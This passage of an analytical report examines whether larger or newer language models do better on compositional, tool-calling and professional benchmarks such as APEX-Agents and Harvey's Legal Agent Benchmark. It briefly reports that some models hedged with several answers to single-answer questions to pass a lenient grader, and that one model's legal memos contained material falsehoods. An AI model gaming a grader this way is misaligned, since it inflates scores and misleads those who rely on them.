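Studies that look for reversals will find some, so it helps to know how often they occur across all possible comparisons. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open-weight models from four families on questions about images, again without tools. It divided eight benchmarks into narrow subtasks and compared every pair of model sizes within each family. It counted a reversal when the smaller model got at least five more questions right than the larger one on a subtask with at least 20 questions.

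When the larger model had to have at least twice as many total parameters, 326 reversals remained in 9,768 comparisons (3.3%). The larger model led by five or more questions in about half of these comparisons, and most of the rest were close. Reversals were rarer between the smallest and largest models in a family, at 9 in 666 comparisons (1.4%).

Many of these reversals will be due to chance. Without the size requirement, there were 375 reversals in 10,434 comparisons, and only 16 were statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. By the same standard, 2,478 results favoured the larger model. The correction is strict, though, and some reversals recurred across model families from different developers. On a jigsaw task, where the model picks the missing piece of a picture, Qwen3-VL scored 84% at 4B and 62% at 32B, and Molmo 2 scored 79% at 4B and 59% at 8B.

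Saxena and colleagues then asked both models in each pair to reason step by step. Of the 375 reversals, 96 remained and 101 turned into a lead of at least five questions for the larger model. Reversals mostly disappeared on university-level questions, but over 40% remained on two benchmarks that depend more on perception. Some of the change came from the smaller models, which became less accurate with step-by-step reasoning in 251 cases.

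The 3.3% figure applies to single questions about images and may not hold for agents. Still, it is a reasonable starting point for a buyer comparing two models of different sizes from the same family who has no results for the task.

### Ability, disposition and prompting

The visual tasks on which smaller models still outperform larger ones after step-by-step reasoning are the most likely to reflect a real difference in ability. On the jigsaw task, the smaller Qwen3-VL and Molmo 2 models also stayed ahead when the researchers reordered the answer options, although the lead of Qwen's 4B model over its 32B model shrank from 30 questions to nine. Even here, size may not be the cause, because Qwen's 4B and 32B models use different image encoders, the components that turn a picture into input for the language model, and models in a family can differ in their training.

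The division results reflect disposition, since one added sentence was enough to make the largest models search. The vault game results probably do too, but Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues didn't try a similar hint there, so the larger models may not have realized that a machine was possible.

Prompting removes some of the other reversals, though it is hard to say how many. Wei and colleagues found that a single worked example flattened or reversed the four trends that were still falling at 540B. The brevity instruction probably helps on some questions, but Hakim's selection makes it impossible to estimate how much. The division experiment is the most directly useful for someone building an agent, because a more capable model may be less likely to use a tool if its name and description don't show that it can do the job.

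## Tests that require several dependent parts to fit together

Deciding to call a tool is only one step in a longer job. Models usually score lower on multi-component tasks, such as the expense audit, than on single calls, but a buyer can't tell from that alone whether a larger or newer model is worth having for these tasks. Larger and newer models might be no better at combining parts, or might improve more slowly at combining them than at the parts themselves. They might also improve just as much at both, and score lower on the combined tasks only because those tasks are harder.

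### How errors compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 2 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 12% | Under 0.1% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 90% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 98% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
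| 99.5% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 138 steps |

The last column is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p). Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate, which doubles this length. On a benchmark of single calls, the same improvement would add half a percentage point to the score, which few people would notice.

The table also shows how two tests can find different gaps between the same two models. If a larger model gets 95% of steps right and a smaller one 90%, the larger model leads by 9 percentage points on two-step tasks and by 24 on 20-step tasks. On 100-step tasks it leads by less than a point, because both models nearly always fail. Tests with very short or very long tasks could therefore make it seem that size hardly matters.

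Real agents don't fit the formula exactly. Many recover from mistakes, since a failed call often returns an error message and the agent can try again. Mistakes may also cluster on a few hard tasks. Both effects make whole-task scores higher than pⁿ. But one mistake can also cause others, which makes scores lower. For example, an agent that misreads the limit in the expenses policy may apply the wrong limit to every claim in the spreadsheet.

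### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires almost nothing except reliability. The model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn it was given one word and had to look up and add the word's number to a running total. It needed no outside knowledge or plan, and it had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

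The tests covered Qwen3 at 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B, and Gemma 3 at 4B, 12B and 27B. All except the two 4B models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which implies an average accuracy of about 95% per turn at most. In both families, larger models lasted for more turns. Their advantage can't have come from knowing more, because every fact was in the prompt. Having a model answer several times and combining the answers didn't reproduce the gain from size.

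Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to vary how many of its totals were wrong. Even with a fully correct record, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the record contained more errors, and larger models were no better at resisting the effect of those errors.

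Earlier mistakes did not hurt the performance of models trained to reason before answering, and these models could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it answered directly, while DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model, so the two have the same number of parameters. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. All four models are more than a year old, but V3 and R1 show that a later release can do better on long tasks without being larger.

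The step counts don't apply to tool use, because an agent with a calculator wouldn't track the total itself. Earlier mistakes probably still affect later steps, because an agent's context keeps every call it has made.

### Whole clinical cases

A medical exam allows a direct comparison of scores on parts and wholes. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* (Cha, Zhao and Zong, 2026) uses 189 patient cases from the Chinese medical licensing exams of 2017 to 2021. The cases contain 473 multiple-choice questions, with two to four per case, for instance on the diagnosis and then the treatment. A model passed a case only if it answered every question correctly. The all-pass rate used for professional tasks is strict in the same way.

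| Qwen2.5 model | Questions right | Whole cases right | Cases expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 74.4% | 48.1% | 48.4% |
| 32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.2% |

The last column gives pⁿ for each case, where p is the model's overall accuracy on single questions. These predictions match the actual results almost exactly. Cha and colleagues did a similar calculation for four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and their predictions were within about three points of the results.

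They point out that the gap between question and case scores fell from 26.3 points to 13.5 as the model grew, and suggest that larger models are better at keeping up their performance across a case. But the 32B model's higher question score explains the narrowing without any such skill, because answering more questions correctly also raises the case score. A 15-point gain on questions produced a 28-point gain on cases.

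The study could not have detected skill at combining answers, because the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation. A wrong diagnosis could not affect the model's choice of treatment, although a physician judged that later questions depended on earlier ones in 156 of the cases. So the results show how much of the difficulty of a whole case comes simply from multiplying the chances of getting each question right.

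Release date did not predict these scores well. Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in June 2025, passed 71.4% of cases, while Qwen2.5-32B, released in September 2024, passed 76.2%. That difference could be due to chance, and a Chinese exam may favour Qwen, a Chinese model.

### Long chains of tool calls

In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 52 tasks that each require a chain of 2 to 20 calls. They also gave the models 309 ordinary BFCL questions. OpenAI's models came from several price tiers, which are only a rough guide to size.

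| Model | Ordinary questions | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (cheaper tier) | 66.7% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (cheaper tier) | 79.3% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (cheaper tier) | 76.1% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5% | 98.1% |

On ordinary questions, the cheaper models scored between five points lower and four points higher. On chains, they trailed by 13 to 23 points in all three generations, and gaps that large would occur less than 3% of the time between equally good models. Scores are mostly higher on the chains because their functions are simple, such as finding the circumference of a circle, while many of the ordinary questions come from real users, and models do worse on those.

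Newer models were not reliably better at chains. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scored 98.1%, the same as GPT-5.6 Terra, which came out more than a year later. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 80.8%, lower than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 90.4%, although with 52 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

These scores come from the usual method, in which the model writes each call as a separate structured request. Patel and colleagues also had each model write one short program containing all the calls. On chains of 12 or more calls, models scored 18.8 points higher on average with programs. Sonnet 5 rose to 96.2% on the full set of chains, so its score in the usual format had understated its ability. GPT-4.1 fell to 40.4% because it wrote line breaks incorrectly, which crashed its programs.

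The test is seriously limited as a measure of how well models combine function calls, because the functions never ran and only returned the arguments the model had sent. To pass a circle's circumference to the next function, for example, the model had to work out the circumference itself. The chains test whether a model can write a long sequence of correct arguments, but not whether it can read a real result and use it. Only ten chains have 13 or more calls.

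### Using one result in the next call

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, tested only the step that those chains leave out, filling in a call's arguments. They used NESTFUL, a benchmark in which later calls need values from the results of earlier ones. They told the model which tool to call and gave it the earlier results. A single wrong value made the whole answer wrong.

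Yu, Sun and colleagues tested five open-weight models of 7B to 8B, four of which other developers had trained specifically for tool calling. None got more than 10.8% of the NESTFUL calls exactly right. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on the benchmark's training questions and had it choose among several attempts at each answer, and it reached 38.8%. Both steps used a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations just before the model writes a value to estimate whether that value will be right. Ordinary fine-tuning on 500 labelled examples, without the probe, reached 35.8%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the probe.

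On this task, a trained 8B model was competitive with four much larger frontier models, which scored between 31.0% (Qwen-3.6-Plus) and 42.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) with three worked examples in the prompt. Some of what the 8B model learned may have been the benchmark's own way of referring to an earlier result, because the frontier models also gained four to nine points from seeing the examples. The result is still useful to a company that wants its agent to follow the company's own conventions, but it doesn't show that the 8B model became as good at reasoning as Opus 4.7.

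The effect of size depended on training. After the same training, Qwen3-14B scored 42.6% on NESTFUL and the 8B model scored 38.4%, before any selection among multiple attempts. The 14B model also led by seven points on ParamBench, which tests cloud-networking calls with arguments nested several layers deep, but it was slightly behind on four of the other five benchmarks. Either lead could be due to chance, but both were on the benchmarks that require the most care with structure.

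For Qwen3 models without this training, quadrupling the parameters brought no visible improvement. The 8B, 14B and 32B instruction-tuned versions scored 31.7%, 26.3% and 31.4% on ParamBench, and all three scored about 36% on ComplexFuncBench, another test of dependent calls. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of the trained models, which started from base versions.

### Combining facts without tools

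An agent sometimes has to combine facts from memory, for example to work out which of two laws came into force first. Larger models can recall more facts, but may not be better at combining them. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), earlier experiments showed that larger models are better at recalling the first fact in a two-step question but hardly better at the second step. The models tested in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) could recall single facts almost perfectly. But at every size, they scored at chance on two-step questions about subjects that had appeared only in single-fact training questions.

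In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) checked more strictly for missing knowledge. They asked about dates and the order of events, and counted a question only if the model had given every underlying fact correctly and consistently when asked in several wordings. Three models with 7B to 8B parameters knew 88% to 90% of the facts. On questions that combined two facts, Qwen3-8B failed none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B failed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19.

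The gap between Qwen3 and DeepHermes is too large to be luck, even with so few questions. Qwen3 learned to reason from rewards for correct answers, while DeepHermes learned by imitating written reasoning. They also started from different base models, so the training method may not be the only cause. Every model failed most of the questions that chained six or more facts.

Letting the models write out their reasoning removed 70% to 75% of the failures. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in doing several steps without writing them out, which a modern agent normally doesn't have to do. Retrieving the right facts may still not be enough. In a smaller test, Yu, Xing and colleagues put all the necessary facts in the prompt and asked Qwen2.5-7B about invented families, places and quantities. In 36 cases, it answered every sub-question correctly. It then got the combined question wrong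 in 28 of them (78%), based on the results for each type of question, though the paper's own total is 88.9%. A company that plans to pair a small model with a good database should separately test whether the model can combine the facts it is given.

### Noticing that the parts conflict

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models of up to 27B parameters on chains of up to 128 artificial rules, such as "if A then B" and "if B then C". Given that A holds, the model had to say whether the last item was true, false or indeterminate. At 128 steps, all seven instruction-tuned models answered correctly in all 20 trials. The worst of the nine reasoning models scored 70%.

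This apparent exception to compounding may not be real, because the correct answer to all of these questions was "true". A model that ignored the rules and always answered "true" would have scored 100%.

The next test suggests that some of the models were doing something close to that. Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted a step in the middle of the chain, and counted "indeterminate" as correct. The instruction-tuned models mostly kept answering "true". Six of them scored zero, and the seventh, with 24B parameters, was right once in 320 trials. The reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%, and the larger ones didn't always score higher. An 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's 20B gpt-oss at 72.5%, while a 14B DeepSeek model scored 52.5%.

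The prompt did not include an instruction to answer "indeterminate" when the rules conflicted, so some models may have scored low because they understood the word differently. But company policies and medical records do contain contradictions, and a good score on chains without conflicts is not evidence that a model would notice them.

### Finding the right tools among thousands

In most of these tests the model already has the tools or facts it needs. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates a software company with more than 18,000 tools, too many to describe in a prompt, so the agent has to search for tools by describing what it needs.

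On 175 office tasks, GPT-5 completed 44.6% when the researchers supplied the right tools and 42.3% when it had to find them. The cheaper GPT-5-mini completed 38.9% with the tools supplied and 22.9% when it had to find them. Having to find the tools widened the gap between the models from about 6 percentage points to about 19.

GPT-4.1 completed some tasks when it was given the tools but failed them when it had to search for the tools. Search errors explain at most half of these failures. In the other half, it found the right tools but neglected the instructions, for example by deleting only some of the code repositories when the task was to delete them all.

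Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Ten were simple, such as deleting a resource, and seven were composite, such as repairing a broken web application. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 each completed nine of the simple tasks, and GPT-5-mini completed two. No model completed more than one of the composite tasks.

When every score is zero or one out of seven, the test can't show whether a better model helps with composite work. The same is true of the 100-step tasks in the table above. An agent that gets 90% of steps right would complete an 18-step task about 15% of the time, or one in seven. Besides compounding errors, the agents tended to assume the most common cause of a fault without checking, leave repairs unfinished and not test whether the application worked afterwards.

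Scores this low can rise, as they did on TravelPlanner, an older test of planning trips under many constraints. GPT-4 satisfied single constraints fairly often but produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reasoning models later reached about 10%, and about 65% when separate programs checked their plans. The Azure results also come from 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

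### Too many tools at once

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested how having tools for many kinds of work affects an agent's performance. Ten models attempted tasks from seven benchmarks of search, coding, reasoning and tool use. They first attempted each task with only the tools for that kind of work, and then with the tools for every kind.

| Model | Relevant tools only | All tools together | Relative loss |
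|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.6 | 26.1 | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.5 | 30.9 | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-Next | 36.4 | 32.6 | 10.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9 | 37.0 | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.9 | 29.7 | 9.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 | 30.5 | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.4 | 32.4 | 27.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7 | 39.1 | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4 | 45.0 | 7.0% |
| GPT-5 | 60.9 | 47.1 | 22.7% |

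The most relevant result for anyone considering a model of about 100B parameters is that gpt-oss-120b's score on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, fell from 63 to 26. A larger model would not necessarily have lost less. Qwen3-235B lost nearly as much, while Qwen3-Next, a newer model with 80B total parameters, lost about 10%. GPT-5 lost more than a fifth of its score and still had the highest average. A model's resistance to distraction is therefore distinct from its capability, and these results don't link it to size.

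Some models gained on search tasks, where they found useful tools that belonged to other benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on BrowseComp rose from 16.2 to 23.1. Patel and colleagues also found that irrelevant tools did little harm on short tasks. Increasing the number of function descriptions to 128 lowered accuracy with ordinary structured calls by only 2.3 points on average. The harm seems to build up over a long task, but the two studies used different tools and models.

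Li, Ming and colleagues also made five models keep working until the conversation reached a set length. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and on some tasks it fell from the start. Agents lost some correct answers they had found in shorter runs. The extra steps let them recover from mistakes but also make new ones.

### Chains of image operations

Model size had the weakest effect in a test that uses images. *VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has 680 questions about pictures that are blurred, rotated or otherwise hard to read. The model can use 32 image-processing tools, and the reference solution to a question uses five of them on average.

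| Qwen3-VL Thinking model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 30.3% | 29.4% |
| 32B | 32.9% | 34.0% |
| 235B | 35.2% | 38.1% |

Without tools, the version of Qwen3-VL that had no reasoning training scored 30.7% at 8B parameters and 36.3% at 235B. That is a gain of a little over one point per doubling of parameters, compared with about six in TAE-Bench and in the AgentFounder experiment. Tools gave this version no consistent benefit at any size. Most of the questions are multiple choice, so guessing accounts for part of every score.

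Newer models improved more. With tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.9% and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51.2%, each using whichever of two tool formats gave it the higher score.

Zhu and colleagues added a list of the correct tools to the prompt for three models. All three improved only slightly, and the 7B model DeepEyes hardly improved at all, so choosing tools was evidently not the main obstacle. The models still had to set each tool's arguments, put the operations in order and interpret the resulting image. Larger models did little better even without tools, so the models may have more trouble seeing the image than combining operations.

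### Whether size and date still help

Overall, model size seems to help about as much with whole tasks as with their parts, though scores on whole tasks start lower. The clinical study supports this most directly, because its whole-case scores can be predicted from the question scores for both the smallest and largest models. In the running-total experiment, larger models were more reliable over many steps even when their first steps were equally good. Every model in TAE-Bench did worse on strategy tasks than on routine ones, but this doesn't show that strategy scores rise more slowly with size.

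The main exceptions are combining facts without writing out the reasoning, and handling contradictory premises and nested arguments. In several tests, model size made little or no difference to these skills, while targeted training or written reasoning often made a large difference. A newer model may therefore do better without being larger, if its developer has trained it for the skill. But a later release date doesn't guarantee improvement. In the chain-length tests, GPT-4.1 did as well as the best model released a year later.

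The length of the trial tasks matters to a buyer. If every candidate model passes nearly all of them, or fails nearly all of them, the cheaper model will look as good as the others. Tasks that the candidates complete about half the time are much more likely to show differences between them.

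## Professional benchmarks and models near 100 billion parameters

A model of about 100B parameters is roughly the largest that fits on a single server GPU, so it is a natural candidate for a bank, law firm or hospital that wants to run its own agent.

### Why organisations want models of this size

At one byte per parameter, a 120B model would not fit in the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU. Developers reduce the memory needed by storing each parameter in fewer bits. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an open-weight model that stores most of its 116.8B parameters in 4.25 bits each. The file is about 65 gigabytes, and the model runs on one 80-gigabyte GPU.

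Smaller machines can also run models of this size. A 4-bit version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super takes up about 60 gigabytes and runs on a Jetson Thor, a compact computer for robots, according to Jetson AI Lab's *Nemotron 3 Super*. vLLM's *Ling 3.0 flash* explains how to run a 4-bit version of that 124B model on a single server GPU or on Nvidia's desktop DGX Spark.

Confidentiality is the main reason to run your own model. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenMedEval* that a hospital that does so can keep patient data behind its firewall, even while fine-tuning on its records. The hospital still has to secure the machine and its logs, so their claim that open models eliminate privacy concerns entirely goes too far. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, adds in *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research* that a firm can inspect all of an open-weight model's reasoning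 and tool calls. Harvey also cites cost, and put the price of matching the best closed models at roughly $50 per legal task.

### Current models between 80B and 130B

Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* ranks open-weight models by a Progress Index, which estimates general ability from results on many tests. These are the main ones near 100B:

| Model | Developer | Total | Active | Progress Index |
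|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 120B | 12B | 284 |
| Ling-3.0-flash-VL | Ant Group | 124B | 5.5B | 281 |
| Ling-3.0-flash-Fin | Ant Group | 124B | 5.1B | 279 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Alibaba | 125B | 10B | 261 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | 128B | None listed | 257 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117B | 5.1B | 240 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | Alibaba | 80B | 3B | 227 |
| Qwen3 Next | Alibaba | 80B | 3B | 225 |
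| INTELLECT-3 | Prime Intellect | 107B | 12B | 221 |

Mistral Medium 3.5 has no separate active parameter count, which suggests it is a dense model. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL has the same parameter counts as Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia released in March 2026 (NVIDIA, *nemotron-3-super-120b-a12b*, 2026). Ling-3.0-flash-Fin is a version of Ling-3.0-flash further trained on financial data (Ant Group, *Ling-3.0-flash-Fin* model card).

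When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it was among the best open models of its size. Five models in the table now rank above it. Ling-3.0-flash-Fin has the same number of active parameters and 6% more in total, but scores 39 points higher. Size can't explain that difference, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of release date either, because the two models come from different developers. Size also predicts little within this narrow range. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, with 74B parameters, scores 269 and outscores four of the larger models in the table and both 80B ones.

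### How APEX-Agents works

In January 2026, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues published *APEX-Agents*, a benchmark of 480 tasks, with 160 each from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. They work at Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tests and training data for AI.

The benchmark is built on 33 simulated projects. For each one, a team of professionals took roles such as partner or analyst, while another expert played the client. Over five to ten days, they sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides. Projects have 166 files on average. The professionals then wrote tasks that an agent can complete only by using those files. The agent has nine applications, such as mail and spreadsheets, with 63 tools in total, but no web search.

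One of the shorter tasks is to work out a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. The agent has to find the share price implied by a valuation model and the diluted earnings per share in the annual accounts, then divide the price by the earnings. Experts who hadn't seen the tasks before worked on 96 of them and took an average of 1.4 hours per task.

Each task has a rubric of one to ten items, about four on average. A language model grades each item separately as met or not met. On 747 items that experts had also graded, its grades matched theirs 98.5% of the time. Every agent attempted each task eight times, and the main score is the average share of attempts that met the whole rubric.

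| Model | Passes on one attempt | Passes at least once in eight | Passes all eight | Average share of items met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 38.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 14.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 14.4% | 0.3% | 11.5% |

The last column shows that gpt-oss-120b met only about one item in seven, so its failures were not near misses. Repeated attempts helped with few tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking did no better, despite having about 1,000B parameters. Gemini 3 Flash also beat the more expensive Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.4%.

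### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey launched its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) with more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of law. In each task, the agent receives a folder of client documents and an instruction like one a partner would give an associate, and must produce a finished document. In one public task, the agent reviews the contracts of a company up for sale and reports which ones restrict a change of ownership. The rubrics contain more than 75,000 items, or about 62 per task, far more than in APEX-Agents. Outside testers run a separate set of 120 private tasks, which model developers can't train on.

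Both benchmarks report an all-pass rate, so an answer that misses one item in the rubric fails the task. Harvey's reason is that a legal document that misses one issue can be materially incomplete. Here is a made-up rubric for a memo on the sale of a company, with one agent's results:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| The largest customer can end its contract if the owner changes | Met |
| That customer's consent must be in writing | Met |
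| A later amendment cut the notice period from 60 days to 30 | Met |
| The office lease treats a sale of shares as a transfer of the lease | Met |
| The landlord cannot unreasonably refuse consent | Met |
| The software licence has no restriction on a change of owner | Met |
| The company's $12 million bank loan falls due on the day of the sale | Missed |
| The memo has a clause number for every finding | Met |
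| The memo lists the consents to obtain before the sale | Met |
| The memo is a Word file with the requested name | Met |

The agent met 90% of the items and scored zero. Zero seems fair here, because a client who relied on the memo could complete the purchase and immediately owe $12 million. But the agent would also have scored zero if it had found the loan and only misnamed the file. An all-pass rate therefore doesn't measure how serious the failures were.

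Requiring an agent to meet every rubric item is much stricter when the rubric is long. If an agent met each of 62 items 96% of the time, independently, it would pass only about 8% of tasks. Long rubrics also magnify grading errors. A grader that wrongly failed 1% of items would reject almost half of all perfect answers graded on a 62-item rubric, compared with about 4% on a four-item one. A single faulty item can make a task impossible to pass. Harvey recently removed 17 unsolvable items from its private tasks, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), so up to 17 of the 120 tasks may previously have been impossible.

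### The current leaders

Scores on APEX-Agents have risen very quickly. When Mercor announced Gemini 3.5 Flash's results, the model had the best score on the original version, 49.6%. In July, Mercor discovered that some models gave several answers to questions with only one right answer. This raised their scores because the grader checked only whether the right answer was present.

*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that replaced the original benchmark in September. The new version has 240 tasks, with clearer information in the project files, and a hedged answer to an item gets no credit. The clearer tasks also raised scores overall, so January's 24.0% isn't directly comparable with current results. Claude Fable 5.1 led in September with 68.6%. By late November, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 84.2%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

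None of Mercor's top five models is near 100 billion parameters. The only open-weight model among them is Tencent's Hy4, which scored 77.6%. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* includes Hy4, so it isn't a candidate for a single GPU.

Legal work remains much harder to complete. On November 19, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's run of the private LAB tasks with an all-pass rate of 27.1%, although it met 96.3% of the items. It passed more tasks than it would have if its errors were independent, so its mistakes probably cluster in certain tasks.

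Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the only model on Vals AI's leaderboard known to have close to 100 billion parameters, passed 3.75% of the tasks, or about four or five. It used almost as many tokens per task as GPT-6.2 Astra, which passed 16.25%, so its low score probably wasn't just due to stopping early.

Ten other models on the board have published sizes. Liu and colleagues list most of these sizes, and those of the two Inkling models come from Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*.

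| Model | Total parameters | All-pass rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120B | 3.75% | $0.37 |
| Inkling Small | 276B | 2.92% | $0.18 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 309B | 13.33% | $0.09 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320B | 10.42% | $0.32 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 428B | 7.50% | $0.47 |
| Inkling | About 1,000B | 3.75% | $1.25 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,020B | 13.75% | $0.22 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2,400B | 15.42% | $3.36 |
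| Qwen4-Max | 2,400B | 21.25% | $12.87 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2,800B | 12.92% | $4.14 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2,800B | 11.67% | $9.00 |

Larger models tend to do better. The correlation between the all-pass rate and the logarithm of total parameters is about 0.65, so size accounts for roughly 40% of the variation. But Inkling is about eight times the size of the Nemotron model and passed the same number of tasks. MiMo-V2.6-Flash has 15B active parameters to Nemotron's 12B, yet it passed more than three times as many tasks as Nemotron. A gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time between equally good models.

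MiMo-V2.6-Flash also cost a quarter as much per task, so saving money is a poor reason to choose the 120B model if a firm is willing to rent. But a firm that insists on using its own hardware would need at least two 80-gigabyte GPUs to run MiMo-V2.6-Flash, because the weights alone would take up about 155 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter.

Newer models did better in some cases but not others. GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as many legal tasks as GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, but Kimi-K3.1-Pro did slightly worse than Kimi-K3. Claude Fable 5.2, which is much newer and more expensive than most models on the leaderboard, passed 5.0% of tasks, only one or two tasks more than Nemotron. General skill at using tools did not guarantee a high score either. GPT-6.1 Terra, one of the two highest-scoring models in TAE-Bench, came last of 44 with 1.67%.

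The ranking also depends on what counts as a failure. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses a different harness and gives no credit for a document that contains a materially false statement. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads that version, passing 20.8% of tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the rubric items than Astra for Law did (96.0%) but passed only 8.9% of tasks. It averaged 1.68 material falsehoods per task, compared with 0.03 for Astra for Law. A rubric that lists only what a document should include can miss false statements that a lawyer would consider disqualifying.

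### Two sizes from one developer

OpenAI's gpt-oss models allow a closer test of size because the company released the 20B and 120B versions on the same day and used the same methods to teach them reasoning and tool use. The larger model has 5.6 times as many total parameters but only 1.4 times as many active ones. It also took about ten times as much computing time to train, so the two aren't perfectly matched.

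Users can set either model to low, medium or high reasoning effort, which changes how much it writes before answering.

| Test | 20B, low effort | 120B, low effort | 20B, high effort | 120B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, with tools) | 57.5% | 72.9% | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 37.4% | 47.9% | 60.7% | 62.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science, with tools) | 58.0% | 68.1% | 74.2% | 80.9% |
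| Tau-Bench Retail (customer service, with tools) | 35.0% | 49.4% | 54.8% | 67.8% |
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 40.4% | 53.0% | 42.5% | 57.6% |
| HealthBench Hard | 9.0% | 22.8% | 10.8% | 30.0% |

At low effort, the larger model leads by 10 to 15 points on every test. At high effort, its lead disappears in mathematics and nearly disappears in software repair, but grows to 19 points on HealthBench Hard. The mathematics result is partly a ceiling effect, because neither model can score much above 98%. Software repair has no such ceiling, and the smaller model could also make up for its size there by reasoning for longer.

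Extra reasoning hardly helped the small model with health questions, which fits the evidence that smaller models store fewer facts. But that can't fully explain the larger model's advantage, because it also keeps a 13-point lead in customer service, where the agent can look up the order and is given the shop's rules. That lead is about five points per doubling of total parameters, close to the figure for TAE-Bench.

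A buyer who compared these models on mathematics would conclude that the 20B version was just as good, which would be a serious mistake if the buyer needed a medical assistant.

### Medical exams

Bi and colleagues made the widest comparison of open-weight models in medicine, testing 172 models with 0.5B to 671B parameters on 326,100 multiple-choice questions. About 99.9% of the questions are in Chinese, and most come from exams for doctors at four stages of their careers.

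Training for reasoning made more difference than size. All ten of the highest-scoring models had it, and Bi and colleagues report that such models beat general-purpose ones by 20 to 40 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi4-Reasoning, with 14B parameters, scored 95.5% on US medical licensing questions, about the same as Llama-3.1-405B at 95.0%. On the Chinese exams, Phi4-Reasoning scored 72.5% and Llama scored 52.0%. Phi4-Reasoning is also newer, so the effects of release date and training can't be separated here either.

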